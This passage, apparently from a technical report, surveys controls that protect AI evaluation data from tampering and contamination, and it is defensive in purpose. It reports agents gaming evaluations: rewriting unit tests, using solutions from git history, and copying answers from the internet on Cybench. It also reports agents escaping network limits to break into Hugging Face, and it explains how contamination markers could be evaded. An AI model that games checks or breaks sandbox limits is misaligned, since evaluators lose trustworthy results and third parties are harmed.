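All these methods therefore depend on a trusted sample, drawn from the same cases, that the attacker can't reach. An attacker who knows in advance which 100 cases people will check can leave those cases alone and corrupt the other 400. Editing the human verdicts takes even fewer changes. In the PPI example, changing four of them from fail to pass raises B's corrected score from 76.5% to 80.5%, which puts it ahead of A's true 80%. Without the correction, the same four-point rise would take 20 extra passes among the 500 cases.

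## Access, provenance and isolation controls: what is recommended and what has been tested

A team has to protect its hand-checked sample, test cases, rubrics and scorers. Security agencies and companies recommend many ways to do this, though most were writing about training data.

### What the guidance covers

In May 2025 the NSA (2025), a US intelligence agency, issued guidance on AI data security with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers the data that organisations use to develop, test and operate AI systems. The agencies recommend practices that include cryptographic hashes, signed revisions, access controls and an append-only record of changes. Their detailed advice is mostly about training; for example, if a database fails its certificate check, the organisation should abort the training run and audit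 the database. A team could apply the same rule before an evaluation run.

Some industry frameworks mention evaluation data by name. Google's *Risk Self Assessment* asks whether an organisation can detect and reverse malicious or accidental changes to its "training, tuning, or evaluation data". But it links this question to data poisoning, which Google defines as altering a model's training data, and the first control it lists is sanitising training data. Google says only that its controls "may help".

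Huang's MAESTRO framework treats evaluation and monitoring as a separate layer. The threats it lists for this layer are poisoned benchmarks, malicious code in monitoring tools, attacks that shut down the evaluation, and false monitoring data that hides incidents. For each layer, it recommends controls tailored to the threats "as listed above", but that list does not include any controls. Most of its general remedies, such as adversarial training and explainable AI, would do little to protect a stored label.

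Evaluation data poisoning is risk 6.1 in Databricks' framework, which the company's *Agentic AI Security* extends to 97 risks and 73 controls. One control is to register prompts so that each version is recorded, and a team could do the same with its judges' rubrics. The introduction describes the mitigations for every risk as "concrete and actionable" but gives no test results to show whether they work.

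In January 2026, CAISI, the AI standards centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the most specific official advice on benchmarks, a draft of recommended practices titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It invited comments until the end of March. According to DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a French-language article, the draft recommends canary strings, unique sequences that the owner puts into a test set to check later whether a model has been exposed to it.

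In July, government bodies from nine countries and the European Union built on the draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They advise evaluators to read test items where possible, compare automatic graders with human graders on a representative sample, and record each change to a rubric, the reason for it, and its effect on the results. The document is for evaluators who use existing tests, and it leaves most questions about agents to other publications.

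### Hashes, signatures and logs

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the code, and with modern hash functions nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. If the retailer records the hash of its 500 refund cases, the harness can recompute it before every run and stop if the two differ. The recorded hash must be stored where the editor can't change it, because anyone who can replace both the file and the hash can make them match.

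The NSA also recommends checking hashes on download. Some datasets contain only links to files on other people's websites, and anyone who buys an expired domain can change what its links return. Buying enough domains to poison one large image collection could cost as little as $60. A benchmark built on links has the same weakness. If the dataset's owner publishes a hash of each linked file, users can discard the files that have changed, but they would also discard files that changed for harmless reasons.

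A digital signature shows whose key was used to sign a file. The signer uses a private key to produce a code from the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. An editor without the private key can't produce a valid signature for an altered file. The NSA recommends that whoever revises the data sign the revision.

An append-only log preserves the history of changes. In a common design, each entry's hash also covers the previous hash:

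h_i = H(h_{i−1}, entry_i)

If an intruder rewrites entry 40 of 100, the hashes from entry 40 onwards no longer match. The intruder could recompute those hashes, but anyone who had kept a copy of the latest hash would notice the change. If nobody had kept a copy, the intruder could recompute the hashes or delete the last few entries without being detected.

### A valid signature on a wrong label

In the day-41 refund case, the correct label is "hold for a supervisor". Suppose the labeller records this and the dataset's owner signs the file, but someone later changes the label to "full refund" so that a lenient version of the agent will pass. When the harness next starts, the file's hash won't match the signed one, and the run will stop. The team can then compare the file with the signed version to find the altered record.

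Now suppose the labeller misread the purchase date on Monday and wrote "full refund" herself, and the owner signed the file without checking the case. On Friday the hash matches and the signature is valid, so in that run and every later one, the scorer fails any version of the agent that correctly waits for approval. The signature may even do harm if people take it as evidence that somebody checked the label.

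The check also blocks corrections until someone signs them. When an engineer fixes the label, the hash changes and the harness stops, as it should. But if getting a signature is slow, the team may keep using the old file. An insider with signing rights can still sign a false label, although the log will then contain a signature made with that person's key.

In its guidance, the NSA acknowledges a similar limit in content credentials, which are signed records of a media file's origin and edits. They help establish where the file came from but don't show whether its content is true.

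### Who wrote a label, and who approved it

To find out why a label is wrong, a team needs its history. A useful record for each case would include the original trace, the labeller, the date, the version of the refund policy and the reason for every later change to the label. If an intruder has used a labeller's account, the team can also use the record to find which other cases to recheck.

Such records help only if they are accurate, as the false README files in the experiment with poisoned research data showed. The audit that protected the agents compared several sources instead of relying on the dataset's own description.

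A team can also require one person to propose a change and another to approve it. An intruder who took over a single account, as one of the LangSmith flaws allowed, could then propose a false label but not apply it. This doesn't stop two people who collude, or an edit that looks sensible. The approver should check each new label against the refund policy without knowing which version of the agent it favours. Afterwards, the team can regrade saved outputs with the old and new labels to see which version the changes help. If six corrections all help the version a manager wants to ship, the team should check them again, though honest corrections can also favour one version by chance.

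A team that edits a judge's rubric should do more than read the new text. It should keep every version, so that it can regrade the same outputs under each, and test each new version on labelled cases from the material the judge will actually grade. Those tests would expose rubric-induced preference drift, in which the judge's accuracy falls on that material but not on the benchmark.

The number of cases needed depends on the size of the loss. Suppose the old and new rubrics lead to different verdicts on 35% of comparisons. At the usual 5% significance level, about 30 cases would give the team an 80% chance of detecting a 27.9-point loss, the largest in the published experiments. Detecting a 9.5-point loss would take about 300 cases. The rubric's editor shouldn't see these cases, and the team should replace them periodically, because someone who tries enough edits will find one that does well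 on them by luck.

### Running the scorer where the agent can't reach it

To keep an agent from reading the expected answers or rewriting the checks, the harness can stop the agent, copy only its output into a fresh environment and run the scorer there. CAISI notes that SWE-bench Verified tasks typically restore the original unit tests before scoring, so the agent's edits to them have no effect. It also suggests adding tests that the agent never sees. If these use different values, they can catch a program that merely returns the numbers in the visible tests.

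Separating the scorer from the agent is harder when the scorer has to run the agent's work. Unit tests execute the submitted patch, so hostile code in the patch could interfere with the tests as they run. The harness therefore needs to stop that code from writing to the file that holds the results.

Agents can also look up answers online. CAISI reviewed its runs of Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges, and found that GPT-5 had solved a challenge with an answer or walkthrough from the internet three times, o3 once, and the other models never. These cases are few, but they helped only two of the models, so they could affect a close ranking.

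CAISI now runs coding evaluations offline, but in cybersecurity evaluations it lets agents install software packages and visit approved sites. Blocking all internet access would prevent agents from installing packages, which was their most common use of the internet in CAISI's evaluations. Network restrictions can also fail, as they did when OpenAI agents reached systems well outside their test and broke into Hugging Face.

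CAISI also changed some of its written rules. On CVE-Bench, the security benchmark, it had forbidden models to look up "any additional information" about a vulnerability, although it considered downloading the software's source code reasonable. The new rule allows the download but forbids looking up detailed analyses or exploit code. An agent can ignore a rule, so CAISI recommends reviewing transcripts or using a judge to fail any attempt that breaks one, although the judge is another grader that can make mistakes.

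### Published run logs

Outsiders can check an evaluation more thoroughly when they can read what the agents did. SWE-bench's maintainers publish logs of its leaderboard runs. After people discovered that agents could find solutions in a project's git history (its record of past code changes), others used those logs to assess how much the loophole had affected the results. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access, but learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran it without. CAISI had found no clear statement of the preferred setting in the benchmark's documentation.

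Because the logs are long, CAISI uses language models to search them for cheating and has people review what the models flag. The models did better when they had the intended solution and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. CAISI also combines verdicts from several models. It drew these lessons from its own work and gives no error rates.

Publishing logs can reveal test questions, solutions or a company's secrets. CAISI suggests sharing data on only a representative subset of tasks. A dishonest publisher could also leave out embarrassing runs. Signatures wouldn't reveal the omission unless the publisher had announced in advance which runs it would make.

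### Markers that reveal training on a test set

Hashes and access controls don't stop a developer from training a model on a public test set. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) plants markers in the test set that make such training detectable.

The benchmark's owner chooses B short phrases, such as "Trust your intuition-select one!", and adds each one to a separate group of questions. For each phrase, the owner picks one of the K answer options at random and makes it the reference answer for the whole group, whether or not it is correct. The owner then releases the marked questions in the test set with the normal ones. A model that trains on the set learns to choose the planted option whenever a question contains the phrase. To check whether a model trained on the set, the owner counts the phrases for which the model's most frequent answer is the planted option.

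A model that has never seen the test set can match only by luck. Whichever option it favours for a phrase, the owner's random choice has a 1/K chance of being the same. The probability that such a model gets at least τ matches is therefore

P(at least τ matches) = Σ C(B, i)·(1/K)^i·(1 − 1/K)^(B−i), summed from i = τ to B

With eight phrases and ten options, the probability of at least seven matches is

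8 · 0.1⁷ · 0.9 + 0.1⁸ = 7.3 × 10⁻⁷

or 0.000073%. With only one phrase, an innocent model would match 10% of the time, which is far too often to support an accusation.

Cheng and colleagues replaced a tenth of the questions in each test set with marked ones, then trained five open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on the modified sets. They used eight phrases on MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench-Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Every model matched at most one of the phrases before this training and at least seven after it.

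The results varied more on Alpaca, a dataset of open-ended requests, where ten categories of opening words replaced the answer options. Four of the models matched every phrase, but Llama 2 matched only four of six in one test and four of eight in another. The paper's headline false-positive rate of 0.127% for Alpaca is based on the four-of-six result. For the four-of-eight result, its table gives 5.02%, but the formula gives 0.50%, so the table seems to contain an error.

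Contaminated models can escape detection even when the false-positive rate is low, because detection depends on whether the model learns the markers. Cheng and colleagues don't promise to catch every case. A developer who wanted to train on the test could search for repeated phrases, or remove questions whose reference answers strong models reject. Cheng and colleagues argue that the extra effort of evading detection would itself deter cheating. The false-positive guarantee is also limited because the owner draws the planted options only once. If many clean models favour the same options, an unlucky draw would falsely implicate them together.

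The method also deliberately adds wrong reference answers to a public dataset. If a tenth of the questions are marked and each has ten options, about 9% of the dataset's reference answers will be wrong. Anyone who scores a model without removing the marked questions will get a distorted result, and builders who reuse the dataset may copy the wrong answers into new benchmarks. The method cannot help with benchmarks already released without markers.

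### Private test sets and the cost of secrecy

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that keeping a benchmark's questions or answers private reduces the risk of contamination. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which models' accuracy was up to 13% lower on a non-public counterpart of GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark.

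NIST has started a programme on this principle. As MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reported, it tests models on sequestered datasets so that developers can't train on them. Data owners submit a dataset and its tasks, and learn how leading models perform. Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, also held out the data for DualChem, its 600-question chemistry benchmark. Its head of policy explains in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that the models must never have seen the test. (CAISSI is the new name of CAISI.)

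Secrecy also shuts out the people most likely to find errors. According to FedScoop, the best models get about 67% of DualChem's questions right. Without the questions and answers, a reader can't tell how much of the remaining third is due to wrong reference answers. Experts wrote and reviewed DualChem, but later reviewers disputed many of the answers in Humanity's Last Exam, which experts also wrote.

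Private questions can still leak, because an evaluator who tests a commercial model through its online interface sends the questions to the company that runs it. Al-Lawati and colleagues add that restricted benchmarks can enter training data indirectly, through derived datasets or training one model on another's outputs. Regularly replacing the questions reduces this problem, but it takes a lot of work and makes scores from different years hard to compare.

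Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing tests in a form that models can answer but not learn from. A language model turns a question into a large set of internal numbers and needs only some of them to start answering, whereas ordinary training requires the question's words. The test's owner would publish those numbers with the answer in plain text and withhold the question. Other models represent text differently, so each would need its own translation of the numbers.

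This is a position paper, and its proposal works only if recovering the questions from the numbers is impractical and translation preserves their meaning. If translation changed the meaning, the score would partly measure translation quality. Evaluators also couldn't use the numeric form on a commercial model that accepts only ordinary text or images. Errors would be harder to find, too. For example, a reader who saw only the reference answer to the calculus problem about the hawk could not have discovered that the answer was wrong.

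Owners can allow some scrutiny without releasing everything. They could publish a random sample of questions, let outsiders estimate the error rate, and then stop using those questions. Independent experts could check the remaining questions under a confidentiality agreement. An owner could also publish a hash of the hidden set at the start, so that anyone can confirm it hasn't changed when it is later released. The retailer's cases were never public, so it gives up less outside scrutiny by keeping them secret. It could hide some from the engineers who tune the agent and ask other staff who know the refund policy to check them.

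### Evidence for each control

In the table, "recommended" means that a control is supported by guidance or ordinary software practice rather than by a trial on evaluation data. Hashes and signatures are well established in other software, but their use there doesn't show how many evaluation errors they would prevent.

| Control | Entry point and change it addresses | What can still get through | Support |
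|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures | Storage: later edits to test cases, rubrics or scorers | Labels that were wrong when signed; insiders with a key | Recommended |
| Append-only log | Storage: rewritten or deleted history | False entries from authorised users | Recommended |
| Recorded and audited origin | Logging, labelling and imports: data from unreliable sources | Forged origins; honest mistakes | Tested by experiment, on research data |
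| Separate rights to edit and approve | Labelling, rubrics and scorers: changes by one person or a stolen account | Collusion; plausible but harmful edits | Recommended |
| Rubric tests on hidden target cases | Judge: edits that do harm outside the benchmark | Small losses; kinds of case missing from the sample | Tested by experiment: target cases revealed losses that the benchmark hid |
| Isolated scorer and limited internet access | Scorer: tampering by the agent and copied answers | Hostile code inside the submitted work; failures of isolation | Supported by incidents, including the Cybench lookups |
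| Hidden scoring checks | Scorer: outputs that fit only the visible tests | Faults that the hidden checks don't cover | Recommended |
| Published run logs | Scorer and averaging: undisclosed shortcuts and settings | Runs that the publisher leaves out | Supported by an incident: the git history loophole |
| DyePack markers | Model training: contamination | Models that don't learn the markers; developers who remove them | Tested by experiment on five models |
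| Private test set | Model training: contamination | Leaks; wrong answers that outsiders can't see | Tested by experiment: the GSM8K comparison |
| Contamination-resistant format | Model training: contamination | Recovered questions; translation errors | Proposed |
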